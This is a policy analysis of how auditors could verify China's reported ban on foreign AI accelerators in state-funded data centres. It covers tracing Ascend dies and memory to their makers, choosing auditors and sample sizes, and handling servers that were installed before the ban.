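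Neither estimate gives the odds that a particular card contains a TSMC die. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. They expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, with one die each, the two years' chips would need 2 to 2.2 million dies, plus those lost in packaging. If the higher estimate of TSMC's output is right, TSMC could have supplied nearly all of them. But Patel and colleagues also count SMIC's dies in the total, and the share of each company's dies at any one data centre depends on which batches it received.

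The origin of other parts of a Huawei server is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also made Huawei's data-centre CPU and the switch chips that link its accelerators, again through shell companies. They offer less evidence for this than TechInsights did for the Ascend dies. If Beijing's rule covers only accelerators, an auditor can ignore these parts, but a test based on the cost of the whole server would count them.

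### Foreign memory in the chips of 2026

By 2026 Huawei was moving to a new series, the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects most of its dies to come from SMIC. Memory is now harder to obtain in China than dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and groups them by their likely source of memory.

| Model | Chips in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, possibly from the Chinese maker CXMT |
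| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from stockpiles, stretched by smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

On these figures, 510,000 chips, about a third of the year's output, contain foreign memory. A strict rule on memory would therefore exclude many of the accelerators the ban is supposed to promote, so Beijing has a reason not to adopt it.

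The 430,000 figure depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI starts with 13 million stacks of HBM that reached China before US controls took effect, and assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which makes 10.4 million. It then subtracts the memory in chips Huawei had already made: four stacks in each of 300,000 910Bs and eight in each of 610,000 910Cs, or about 6.1 million. It also assumes that a fifth of packages fail, which raises the total used to 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 working 910Cs.

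Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it assumes that smuggled memory met part of Huawei's needs in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026. It inferred the amount of smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors, and calls that part of the estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues also put the stockpile at 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, so an error in the stockpile figure would make both estimates wrong.

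The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are also in some doubt. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named a source for the memory it was shipping.

Huawei sells some of this memory under its own brand. According to Tom's Hardware, the Atlas 350, a card with the 950PR chip, has 112 GB of "HiBL 1.0", which the article describes as Huawei's proprietary HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory probably isn't HBM, because in a purported photograph of the chip the memory sits too far from the dies. An auditor who saw "HiBL" on a specification sheet still wouldn't know who made the memory.

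The next generation may be even harder to trace. Huawei has told some customers that its Ascend 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to obtain the memory themselves, according to a report by The Information cited in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Two customers could then have chips of the same model and month with memory from different makers. But a state-funded data centre that bought its own memory should have a separate invoice for it, which an auditor can ask to see.

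Auditors may not be able to trace the memory far from that invoice. The Information's sources described packaging firms outside China that attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to nearly useless processors. The packages travel to Hong Kong under the processor's export code, and couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. A Shenzhen broker priced one recent unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The report gives no shipment volumes, and both Korean companies say they comply with export rules. If the report is right, the records for such memory probably end at a broker, and Huawei itself may not know how the memory entered the country.

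### From reading a label to cutting the die

The accelerator's own software is little help in tracing where its parts were made. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) includes the output of Huawei's management tool for a 950PR, and that output doesn't show who made the memory or the dies.

Shan and Patel ran programs on the chip to measure how long each core took to read data from the same addresses. The cores fell into two groups that matched the chip's two dies. An inspector could run a similar test on an idle accelerator without opening the server. The original test revealed the chip's layout but not its factory, and nobody seems to have tested whether timing can distinguish a TSMC-made 910B from an SMIC-made one. Huawei also sells several variants of one model with different numbers of working cores, so a difference in performance wouldn't show which factory made a chip.

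The markings on a chip's package usually include a part number and a date code for the week of packaging. Reading them costs almost nothing, but a technician has to shut down the server and take the heat sink off the accelerator. The card can go back into service afterwards.

Markings can be very informative when the memory has its own package, as it does in a phone. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart several of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Some of the 16 GB Pro Max versions contained Samsung memory and others CXMT memory, including a package marked with CXMT's part number and a date code for week 45 of 2025. On most accelerators, any such markings on the HBM are hidden inside the chip's package.

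The date code is also limited because it gives the week of packaging, not the week a factory made the die. Huawei could have put a TSMC die from 2024 into a package dated 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. A date code from late 2026 therefore makes a TSMC die less likely, but stocks can last longer than analysts expect.

**Lot records.** Factories process wafers in groups called lots, commonly of 25 wafers, and normally record which packaging plant received each lot. The plant records which dies it put into each batch of packages. With both sets of records, an inspector could trace a card from its serial number back to the factory.

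Reading die identifiers with software is the only method that could cover every accelerator in a working cluster. Huawei's ascend-dmi tool displays an identifier for the die, so a script could collect thousands of them overnight. If Huawei's records link each identifier to a wafer lot, matching them would be quick. An outsider without those records could not use the identifiers to trace where the dies were made.

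Huawei would have a motive to record a TSMC die as one of SMIC's, so an inspector should check its records against those of other companies. Suppose Huawei attributes 300,000 finished 910Cs to SMIC, but SMIC's accounts show that it delivered 500,000 good dies. At two dies per package, those would make 250,000 packages, and 187,500 would work if 75% survived packaging. At least 112,500 of the 300,000 must therefore contain dies from elsewhere. The inspector couldn't tell which ones from this calculation, but would know that Huawei's records are wrong. The check relies on SMIC's accounts, which Beijing can obtain much more easily than TSMC's.

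**X-rays.** Computed tomography combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture of the inside of a package. Ahmad and Wagner used it to estimate the size of the memory dies in the CXMT package, and found that the size was consistent with the known density of one of CXMT's processes. They already had the package marking, so the identification did not depend on the X-ray alone.

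An X-ray could show how many memory stacks an accelerator has and how many layers are in each, which would help to expose a false claim about the type of memory. For example, Samsung's stockpiled HBM was mostly eight layers high, and Epoch AI notes that those 16 GB stacks don't fit the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which needs 24 GB stacks. But if TSMC and SMIC made dies to the same design, their outlines could look identical. The card also has to be taken from the data centre to a laboratory, so this method is better for checking a few doubtful cards than a whole hall.

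A laboratory can remove the packaging material, photograph the dies and look for makers' marks. The Samsung memory die in one of the phones had "SEC" on it, for Samsung Electronics. Such a mark could identify the maker of an accelerator's memory, but a logic die may not have one, and its layout mainly reveals the design.

To identify the factory, the laboratory cuts through the die and measures its transistors under an electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner compared a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's N+3 process and a MediaTek phone chip made with TSMC's comparable N6 in this way. The transistor gates were 57 nanometres apart in both chips, but the rows of circuits were 228 nanometres high in SMIC's and 240 in TSMC's. The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, were narrower in SMIC's chip and taller relative to their width. The gate contacts were also in a different place.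 Ahmad and Wagner warn that their fin measurements come from a handful of cuts and that the absolute numbers are approximate.

These are neighbouring processes, not the ones used for the 910B, so an auditor couldn't apply the measurements directly. But they show that two factories leave different traces even when their processes are about equally dense. A laboratory would need reference dies from each factory to recognise those traces reliably. TechInsights has used the same kind of evidence in China's favour. According to its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, observers doubted the phone chip's origin until the company's analysis confirmed that it was made with SMIC's N+3 process.

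Opening a package destroys the chip, so taking apart ten cards from the city's order of 1,024 would cost 1 million yuan at 100,000 yuan a card, before laboratory fees. Few laboratories can do the most detailed work, and SemiAnalysis spent about a year and a half building its own. An inspector could save money by asking for cards that had already failed and were due for scrap, although most of these might come from one bad batch.

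### When the label is false

A Huawei package can contain a Taiwanese die without carrying a false label. A dishonest supplier could go further and sell foreign equipment under a domestic name, as a US case shows.

In November 2019 American prosecutors charged Aventura Technologies, a security-equipment company on Long Island, and seven current and former employees with selling Chinese-made goods as American (Department of Justice, *Aventura Technologies, Inc. and its Senior Management Charged with Fraud, Money Laundering*, 2019). Some items left China already marked "Made in USA", with an American flag and Aventura's logo, according to Newsday's *Aventura Technologies, of Commack, pleads guilty to selling Chinese goods*. The equipment ended up on army and air force bases and on aircraft carriers. Aventura's owner, Jack Cabasso, also wrote to procurement officials to accuse his competitors.

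The investigation of Aventura Technologies began when someone spotted the badge of a Chinese security service in a device's software, according to the South China Morning Post's *Aventura Technologies, which supplies US military, charged with selling illegal Chinese surveillance*. The article put sales to US government customers at $20.7 million or more. Estimates of the total depend on the period. Newsday gave about $88 million for 2010 to 2019, while The Washington Times (2024) reported an official figure of over $112 million for a scheme that ran from 2006.

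Aventura pleaded guilty in March 2024 to illegal importation and to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud (IRS, *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation*, 2024). It agreed to dissolve and to give up more than $3 million in seized assets and a 70-foot yacht (SOFX, 2024). Cabasso and his wife Frances had pleaded guilty the previous December. A court sentenced her to two years' supervised release in October 2024 and scheduled his sentencing for January 2025, according to the Department of Justice.

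For up to 13 years, government buyers relied on labels and suppliers' word when they accepted these goods. Checking the labels for tampering wouldn't have exposed the items that were already marked as American when they left the factory. A supplier who put a Chinese brand on Nvidia cards would also have to disguise the device codes, the firmware and the shape of the board. Such details are much less likely to reveal foreign parts inside a genuine Huawei chip, because the chip runs Huawei's software whoever made its dies.

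### What an auditor can check under each definition

The definition of "foreign" therefore determines how closely an auditor can check a cluster.

| Test of origin | Smallest unit an auditor can check | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's nationality | Each machine | Device queries and sight of the card |
| Approved list | Each machine, if the assessors clarify which versions an entry covers | Exact model and version |
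| Place of wafer fabrication | Production batch | Lot records, with a few chips opened to test them |
| Maker of the memory | Production batch, or one customer's order if the customer supplied the memory | Lot records, invoices, opened chips |
| Domestic share of cost | No physical unit | The manufacturer's costed parts list and contracts |

A laboratory can establish where a chip's die was made, but only by destroying the chip. To draw conclusions about the chips still running, the auditor has to assume that dies in the same batch came from the same place. This is reasonable if the records show that one wafer lot supplied the whole batch. If Huawei packaged dies from TSMC and SMIC in the same week, the auditor will need the identifiers of individual dies to tell them apart, because the chips will share a date code.

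The cost test is the hardest to check by inspection, because taking a chip apart can reveal every component in it but not what Huawei paid for each one.

If Beijing wants to test where wafers were made, it could collect the evidence most easily when a company applies to have a chip approved. The assessors could require the company to file a list of die identifiers and wafer lots for every batch it sells while the approval lasts, and SMIC could confirm the entries for wafers it made. Inspectors at a data centre would then only need to read the identifiers and look them up, and a laboratory could open a few chips each year to check that the list was accurate.

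## Choosing the auditors, the sites and the sample

Auditors need the legal power to demand a Chinese data centre's records and open its servers. Several government bodies have part of that power. Which of them can act depends mainly on who owns the site and how it received public money.

### Who could audit

For a purchase by a city agency or a public university, the finance department is the natural auditor, because Chinese law makes it the supervisor of government procurement. Under the finance and industry ministries' opinion on the domestic product standard, finance departments at county level and above can work with the local industry department and use accounting firms to verify where a product was made and what share of its cost is Chinese. A draft revision of the Government Procurement Law (2026) would also require departments with supervisory duties to spot-check how suppliers carry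 out their contracts. This would suit a ban on foreign chips, because auditors could inspect the delivered servers as well as the bid. The legislature took comments on the draft until 25 July 2026, according to China Briefing's *China's 2026 Legislative Agenda*.

These powers don't apply to every owner, because the draft leaves out the same buyers as the current law, including a state telecoms company equipping its own data centre and a private developer with a city grant.

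The National Audit Office and the local audit offices below it have broader powers. The National People's Congress' *Audit Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) puts state-owned companies under their oversight, along with construction projects that the government funds fully or mainly. Auditors can demand records and electronic data, examine an organisation's assets and information systems, and question other companies. They can also ask customs and tax officials for help. An auditor could trace a server to its reseller, then ask customs what that reseller had imported.

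A private data centre that got 5% of its budget from a city is not "mainly" government-funded. Auditors could still check how the grant was spent, because the law allows special investigations into particular items of public spending. Whether they could open servers the developer bought with its own money is less clear. Beijing could remove the doubt by making consent to inspection a condition of every grant.

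The planning agency and the internet regulator may know the 2025 guidance best, since eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* lists them as believed to be involved in it. But the planning agency no longer inspects major projects itself. The leadership moved that job to the National Audit Office, as Hou Kai, the auditor general, told legislators in 2021. The internet regulator has acted against foreign chips before, in the security review that led to the 2023 restrictions on Micron. The industry ministry has the technical knowledge, but under the two ministries' opinion its local departments only assist the finance departments.

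Outside accounting firms could supply staff for the audits. China had about 11,000 such firms at the end of 2024. However, Lan Fo'an, the finance minister, told legislators in February 2026 that some were failing as gatekeepers and that fraud in the audits of listed companies was frequent. Accountants also have no particular skill at recognising an accelerator board, and a firm chosen and paid by the data centre would have a reason to overlook an Nvidia server.

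It would be better for the National Audit Office to lead the audits and hire engineers itself. The 2021 amendments to the Audit Law allow it to take on people with specialist knowledge, and China's national auditing standards (2010) bind anyone it commissions. The planning agency would have to give the audit teams the text of the guidance and a list of exemptions. Otherwise the teams, like outsiders, could identify an Nvidia server but not tell whether its owner had permission for it.

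### When a city inspects its own project

Suppose a city pays for a data centre, owns it through a municipal company and advertises it to investors, and the city's audit office finds 13 Nvidia servers there. Under the Audit Law, a local audit office answers to both the head of the local government and the audit office one level up, so the auditors would be reporting the breach to the mayor responsible for the project.

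The city may also have an economic reason to be lenient. Chen described a scramble for data centres, and a mayor may fear that strict inspections will send the next developer to a neighbouring county. The draft procurement law forbids finance departments to take part in the purchases they supervise, and the Audit Law tells auditors to avoid activities that could compromise their independence. These rules separate the buyer from the inspector, but both may still work for the same mayor.

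Rotating auditors would weaken that tie. A provincial audit office could take over the data-centre audits and send one city's auditors to another. It should assign them at random each year, because two cities that always inspected each other could agree to go easy. The Audit Law partly supports this, since it lets a higher audit office audit a major matter directly or authorise a lower office to audit a matter within the higher office's jurisdiction.

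If every city in a province wants lenient inspections, rotation won't help much, so central auditors should also recheck some of the sites that local auditors have passed. Say local auditors have passed 40 sites and four of them contain foreign chips. Rechecking 10 sites at random gives a 70% chance of visiting at least one of the four. If the central team finds foreign chips that the local team missed, it should reopen that team's other audits.

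Central auditors also have a conflict of interest when a site belongs to China Mobile or China Telecom, which the central government controls. The planning agency is leading the work on the national network that these companies would mostly run, so it should not choose which of their sites to inspect.

### Which sites to visit

An audit office can't open servers at every site, so it should start where it has reason for suspicion, such as a vague tender or a reseller that has sold restricted Nvidia chips before. Electricity and performance figures can be stronger evidence because they concern the machines themselves. If a centre advertises twice the computing power that its registered accelerators can deliver, either the advertisement or the register is wrong.

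Several weak clues about one site can justify a visit, but an auditor should check whether they are independent. A tender and an award notice, for example, may both be vague because the same clerk reused the same wording.

Auditors should include some sites that show no warning signs. A careful buyer can avoid those signs by using an established reseller, writing a precise tender and keeping the advertised performance low. If auditors visited only suspicious sites, they would never inspect that buyer. Buyers would also learn which signs to avoid.

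Suppose there are 400 covered data centres and the audit office can make 40 visits a year. It could pick 28 sites on suspicion and draw 12 at random from the other 372. If 37 of those 372 have foreign chips, the 12 visits have a 72% chance of reaching at least one of them. Finding none would not show that the group was free of foreign chips, because even if a fifth of the sites were in breach, there would be about a 7% chance that the 12 visits missed them all.

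The random visits also allow a fair estimate of how common breaches are. If 10 of the 28 suspicious sites had foreign chips, that would not mean 36% of all sites did, because auditors chose those 28 because they looked suspicious. Any published figures have to keep the results from the random visits separate from those for the suspicious sites.

A simple random draw gives a site with 50 accelerators the same chance of a visit as one with 10,000. The audit office can group the sites by size and draw a larger share of the large ones, as long as every site has some chance of selection. The central office should make the draw shortly before the visits, so local officials have little time to warn anyone.

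### How many machines to check

Opening a server is more reliable than querying it, but takes perhaps half an hour. Opening every server in a data centre with 1,250 eight-card servers would take about 625 hours, so inspectors have to choose a sample.

Start with individual cards. The site has 10,000 accelerators, of which 100 are foreign. The chance that the first card drawn at random is domestic is 9,900 in 10,000. If it is, 9,899 of the remaining 9,999 are domestic, and so on. The chance of missing every foreign card is the product of these fractions:

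(9,900 / 10,000) × (9,899 / 9,999) × (9,898 / 9,998) × …

with one fraction for each card checked. After 294 cards the product drops just below 5%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one foreign card. More generally, with N items of which K are foreign, the chance of missing them all in a sample of n is

(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

A simpler calculation treats every draw as having the same 1% chance of finding a foreign card. It gives n = log(0.05) / log(0.99), or 299 when rounded up. This is slightly too high because it ignores that inspectors don't check the same card twice. The formula also shows why the size of the cluster matters so little. If 1% of 100,000 accelerators were foreign, the exact sample would be 298, only four more than for 10,000.

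An owner who buys Nvidia servers gets eight Nvidia cards in each, so 104 foreign cards would probably sit together in 13 servers. An inspector who opened 37 servers and checked all 296 cards in them would check more cards than the target of 294, but would have only about a 32% chance of opening at least one of the 13 foreign servers. The cards in a server are usually all alike, so checking the other seven after the first adds almost no information.

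The inspector therefore has to count servers. With N = 1,250 and K = 13, the formula gives a sample of about 256 servers for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 13. Checking them at half an hour each takes 128 hours, or four working days for four people working separately. Since each server is already open, it makes sense to check all eight cards in case someone has replaced just one.

The required sample depends heavily on how many foreign servers the inspector wants to be able to find.

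| Foreign servers among 1,250 | Servers to open for a 95% chance | The same, if a check misses one foreign server in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,188 | Impossible in one round |
| 5 | 563 | 704 |
| 13 | 256 | 320 |
| 50 | 72 | 90 |

A sample of 256 servers would miss a single Nvidia server about 80% of the time, so a clean result doesn't show that the site is free of foreign chips. The audit report should state the smallest number of foreign servers that the sample would reliably have detected, because a total ban forbids even one.

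Checking a quota needs a different calculation, because the inspector has to estimate a share. If about 20% of the 1,250 servers are foreign, a random sample of 206 will usually estimate the share to within 5 percentage points. That would distinguish a site with 30% foreign servers from one with 20%, but not a site with 21% from one with 19%.

The same arithmetic limits tests of where a chip's die came from, because a laboratory destroys each chip it opens. Opening ten cards from a large batch gives a 95% chance of finding a Taiwanese die only if at least a quarter of the cards in the batch contain one.

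### Missed chips and undeclared rooms

The right-hand column of the table allows for errors. If a check recognises a foreign server 80% of the time, the inspector can roughly correct for this by dividing the original sample by 0.8, which raises it from 256 to 320. If the check works half the time, the sample doubles to about 512. This correction fails when there are very few foreign servers. If there is only one, even using the 80% check on all 1,250 would find it no more than 80% of the time, so the inspector would need a second round. A different test would be better for that round, because repeating the same one may not help if the server is disguised well enough to pass, as it would probably pass again.

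If all 13 foreign servers are in an undeclared room that the inspector never sees, the inspector will not find them, even by opening every other server. If six are in the undeclared room and seven are in the declared halls, a sample of 256 has about an 80% chance of finding at least one, not the 95% calculated for all 13. The inspector should therefore finish looking for undeclared rooms before drawing the sample, and draw it from the servers seen on the walk rather than from the owner's register.

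*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculated how many inspections it would take to catch someone secretly training a large AI model on small groups of chips spread over many sites. For a training run of 10²⁵ calculations with 16 chips in each group, inspectors would need to make 24,112 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years. That assumes a visit to the right building always finds the chips. If it finds them half the time, the number rises to 48,224, well above the 30,000 or so inspections that the American workplace safety agency makes each year.

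With 2,048 chips in each group, inspectors need 329 visits a year when every visit succeeds, but 1,525 when half succeed. The number more than doubles because there are so few hidden groups that inspectors have to return to places they have already searched. A Chinese audit of state-funded sites is easier to start because the state knows where it sent the money. The calculation is most relevant to foreign servers that an owner has moved to an unrelated building.

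### Chip registries and random inspection

The idea of inspecting a random sample of AI chips comes largely from research on a different problem, how governments could verify limits on training dangerous AI models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a trace of the model they were training. Governments would track who owned each chip, and inspectors would examine a random sample for traces of a forbidden training run.

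Shavit's formula for the sample size, ignoring an adjustment for how often inspectors visit, is log(1 − p) / log(1 − share × q). Here p is the desired chance of success, "share" is the fraction of chips that took part in the run, and q is the chance that such a chip saved a trace. With p at 95%, a share of 1% and q equal to 1, the formula reduces to the shortcut that gave 299. For a stock of 10 million chips and a run of 10²⁵ calculations, Shavit estimated 232,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of success. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

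Auditing a ban on foreign chips is simpler in one respect. The chip itself is forbidden, so inspectors don't need it to have saved anything, and q depends only on how well they recognise the hardware. They still need a reliable list of what exists.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in under a year. It also suggests registering data centres that use more than 1 megawatt, enough to power roughly 1,000 H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

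Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which included a chip registry. They concluded that controls on known sites and new chips could keep working as violations came to need less computing, but that finding hidden sites would become unworkable. For example, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, and thirteen servers would use only about 0.1 megawatts.

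A Chinese registry would have an unusual gap, because Beijing can force Huawei, but not Nvidia, to report its sales. The registry would therefore list mostly permitted chips, plus any imports that officials had approved. Inspectors would look for accelerators missing from it, though an unregistered card might be either smuggled or just old. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) raises the related problem that someone could add older, unregistered hardware to a registered cluster without the regulator knowing. China would need to register existing foreign chips as well as new domestic ones.

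Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a way to test a registry without visiting the sites. The regulator picks serial numbers at random and gives the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send in those chips. They argue that this would add little to normal repairs, citing a study in which an American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate a cluster of 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, so a few requests would be a small burden but a full sample of 294 would not. Sending in an Ascend chip would also prove only that the owner still had it, so an owner could meet every request and still keep unregistered Nvidia servers in the next hall.

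Most of this research assumes that the inspector wants to find violations and that the owner, possibly a foreign government, may resist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats searching for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. Beijing can get domestic grid, tax and customs records that a treaty inspector would have to negotiate for. But an inspector who works for the city that built the site is less likely to want to find violations, and a larger random sample doesn't correct for that.

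Even a motivated inspector can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. If inspectors had only compared stickers with a list, a larger sample would have produced more false matches. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of the staff present, looking for tampered labels and testing that the equipment works. A Chinese inspector should make the same checks on the sampled servers, and should choose the sample only after arriving so that the owner can't prepare those machines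 in advance.

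## Handling clusters already built, exemptions and penalties

The owner of a state-funded data centre may have bought its Nvidia servers before the 2025 guidance existed. Whether the owner must remove them depends partly on how far the project had progressed, because regulators reportedly ordered removal only at projects less than 30% complete.

### What "30% complete" could mean

The Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, gives a 30% completion figure but no way of measuring it, and the choice of measure can determine whether an owner has to remove foreign chips. Suppose a project has a budget of 1 billion yuan, with 200 million for the building and 800 million for equipment. The building is finished, and the owner has installed 10% of the equipment, worth 80 million yuan. The project is 28% complete by spending (280 million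 yuan), 10% by equipment and 100% by construction. If completion is measured by spending or equipment, the owner has to remove the foreign chips. If it is measured by construction, the project goes to case-by-case review and may keep them.

Spending is easy to manipulate. This project is only 20 million yuan short of the threshold, so the owner could cross it by paying one supplier early. In the Beijing government's tender for AI servers, the supplier could invoice for 30% of the price as soon as both sides had signed the contract. On those terms, a deposit on all 800 million yuan of equipment would come to 240 million, which would bring the project to 44% complete by spending before any servers arrived.

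The result also depends on what counts as the project. If the planning agency had approved a second phase of the same size and work on it had not begun, the 280 million yuan would be 14% of a 2 billion yuan project. An owner that wanted to keep its Nvidia servers would describe the phases as separate projects.

Beijing presumably set a threshold to spare owners who had already spent heavily on foreign chips. If so, the building should count for little, because Huawei servers can use the same hall, perhaps with changes to the power supply and cooling. A better measure of completion would be the number of accelerators the owner had installed and accepted by a fixed date, divided by the number in the funding approval. An auditor could check both numbers against documents. By this measure, the project above would be about 10% complete.

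The date should fall before owners learned of the guidance, because once they knew, they would have rushed to install more chips. Even then, this measure favours an owner who bought Nvidia servers quickly over one who finished the building first. Whatever measure officials use, they should record the percentage, the calculation and the date in each decision. Otherwise an auditor who visits two years later can't tell whether a project was past 30%.

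### Options for chips already installed

Suppose the 80 million yuan bought 40 Nvidia servers with eight accelerators each, or 320 in all. Officials could deal with them in at least five ways.

| Option | Main cost | Evidence an auditor needs | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | Loss on resale, and idle racks until replacements arrive | Serial numbers before removal, a visit afterwards, a record of where each chip went | Moving the servers to another site |
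| Removal by a deadline | A smaller loss, but foreign chips stay in use meanwhile | A fixed list of serial numbers, progress reports, a final visit | Repeated extensions, or new chips passed off as old ones |
| Use until retirement | Little for the owner, but foreign chips stay for years | A fixed list, repair records, the failed cards | "Repairs" that keep adding new foreign cards |
| Recorded exemption | Officials' time to review each case | A dated permit that lists the machines and expires | Favouritism and backdating |
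| Transfer to a privately funded hall | A sale, plus separate power and networking | Proof of payment, the lease, meter readings, a network map | A sham buyer, with the state-funded project still using the chips |

Immediate removal is the most expensive option for the owner. If the servers sell second-hand for 70% of their price, the owner gets back 56 million yuan and loses 24 million. It then has to find domestic replacements, which are in short supply, and adapt its software to them. Developers used to Nvidia's software have been reluctant to switch, according to Free Malaysia Today.

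A deadline reduces the waste. If a server has a working life of five years, a two-year deadline gives the owner 32 million yuan's worth of use from the 80 million it spent. The auditor has to list the serial numbers at the start, because otherwise the owner could buy another ten Nvidia servers before the deadline and say they were there all along.

If the owner may keep the servers until they wear out, officials have to decide how to handle repairs. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 320 chips would need one or two replacements a year. If ten serial numbers change in a year, the auditor should ask to see the ten failed cards. Officials could also forbid foreign replacements, so that the cluster shrinks as its cards fail.

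A permit exempting a data centre from the ban can stay secret from the public, but the audit office needs its own copy before the visit. If the office first sees the permit after finding the chips, it can't rule out that a friendly official wrote it that day. A central register that automatically records when each permit was entered would remove this doubt.

Moving the servers to a private hall is the hardest arrangement to check. The buyer could be a company that the owner controls, paying with money the owner lent it. If a fast network link still joins the two halls, the state-funded project can keep using the Nvidia chips. The reported guidance seems to cover whole projects, so officials might not accept a private hall inside a state-funded project.

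For most sites, a deadline with a fixed list of serial numbers seems the best choice. It gives auditors something definite to check and doesn't force owners to remove their foreign chips before Huawei can supply replacements. Exemptions would then be for the few owners who can show that no domestic chip will do the job.

### Where the removed chips go

Reuters' sources did not say what owners should do with the chips they remove. Destroying the 320 accelerators, which would still be worth 56 million yuan, would be wasteful in a country short of computing power. The owner could return unopened servers to the supplier. It could also sell used ones to a private data centre with no state money, which would comply with the guidance. But if the original exporter needed a US licence, a resale might break the licence's conditions.

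To check a sale, the auditor needs the contract and the buyer's receipt, both with serial numbers, and should look for some of the chips at the buyer's site. The seller could still be using the chips by renting them back over the network, so the auditor should also ask the buyer who its customers are. Audit teams should carry a list of every removed chip so that they can tell where one came from if it turns up in another state-funded data centre.

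### How the United States paid for removal

A large US programme to remove foreign telecoms equipment provides some evidence of how long removal takes and how well officials can check it. Under a March 2020 law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, reimburses carriers with up to 10 million customers for removing, replacing and destroying equipment from Huawei and ZTE.

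Full funding for the FCC's reimbursement program came late. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved costs at $4.98 billion, but Congress first appropriated only $1.9 billion, or 38%. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion, which it did in March 2025. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with money from a spectrum auction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

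Most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. As of the latest report, on 15 June, they had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, up from 13 in the previous report in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Full funding and the approaching deadline may both have contributed to the increase, but the figures don't show how much each did.

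The programme's completion rate also depends on how it is measured. The 53 certified projects are 42% of the total. The FCC had approved claims of $1.49 billion, about 30% of the approved costs, though payments lag behind the work because carriers claim afterwards. Only 12 projects, just under 10%, had been through the FCC's full closing process.

Carriers mentioned trouble getting replacement equipment in about 35% of the 80 progress reports they filed in the spring. They mentioned labour shortages in about 15%, bad weather in 15% and delays with permits or access to sites in 11%. A data centre would have less trouble with weather than a rural phone mast, but the shortage of replacements would probably be worse in China.

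In March 2026 the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau and Wireline Competition Bureau Joint Enforcement Advisory for Rip-and-Replace Program* (2026) warned carriers that extensions would be "difficult to obtain". The FCC turned down two requests that month, but by June it had extended the deadline for most carriers that hadn't finished. Neenan (2026) wrote in September, in *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*, that the FCC had recently granted more extensions. A Chinese deadline could easily slip in the same way, especially if domestic chips remain scarce.

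### How the FCC checks removal and disposal

Carriers must report their progress every 90 days and their spending twice a year. The FCC and the accounting firm Ernst & Young check each claim against invoices and a catalogue of normal prices. Carriers must keep their records for ten years and let inspectors in. They must file a final certification within ten days of the deadline, according to the FCC.

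The disposal rule requires carriers to make the equipment permanently unusable and bars them from sending working equipment abroad. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021) recommends that they keep an inventory, a daily log of what they removed from each site, and a record of everyone who held the equipment before its destruction. Carriers should wipe equipment that stores customers' data before destroying it. They can send equipment that only processes data straight to destruction, and the disposal company should issue a certificate. If Beijing wanted foreign AI servers destroyed, it could have the storage drives wiped first and the accelerators destroyed without wiping, since an accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

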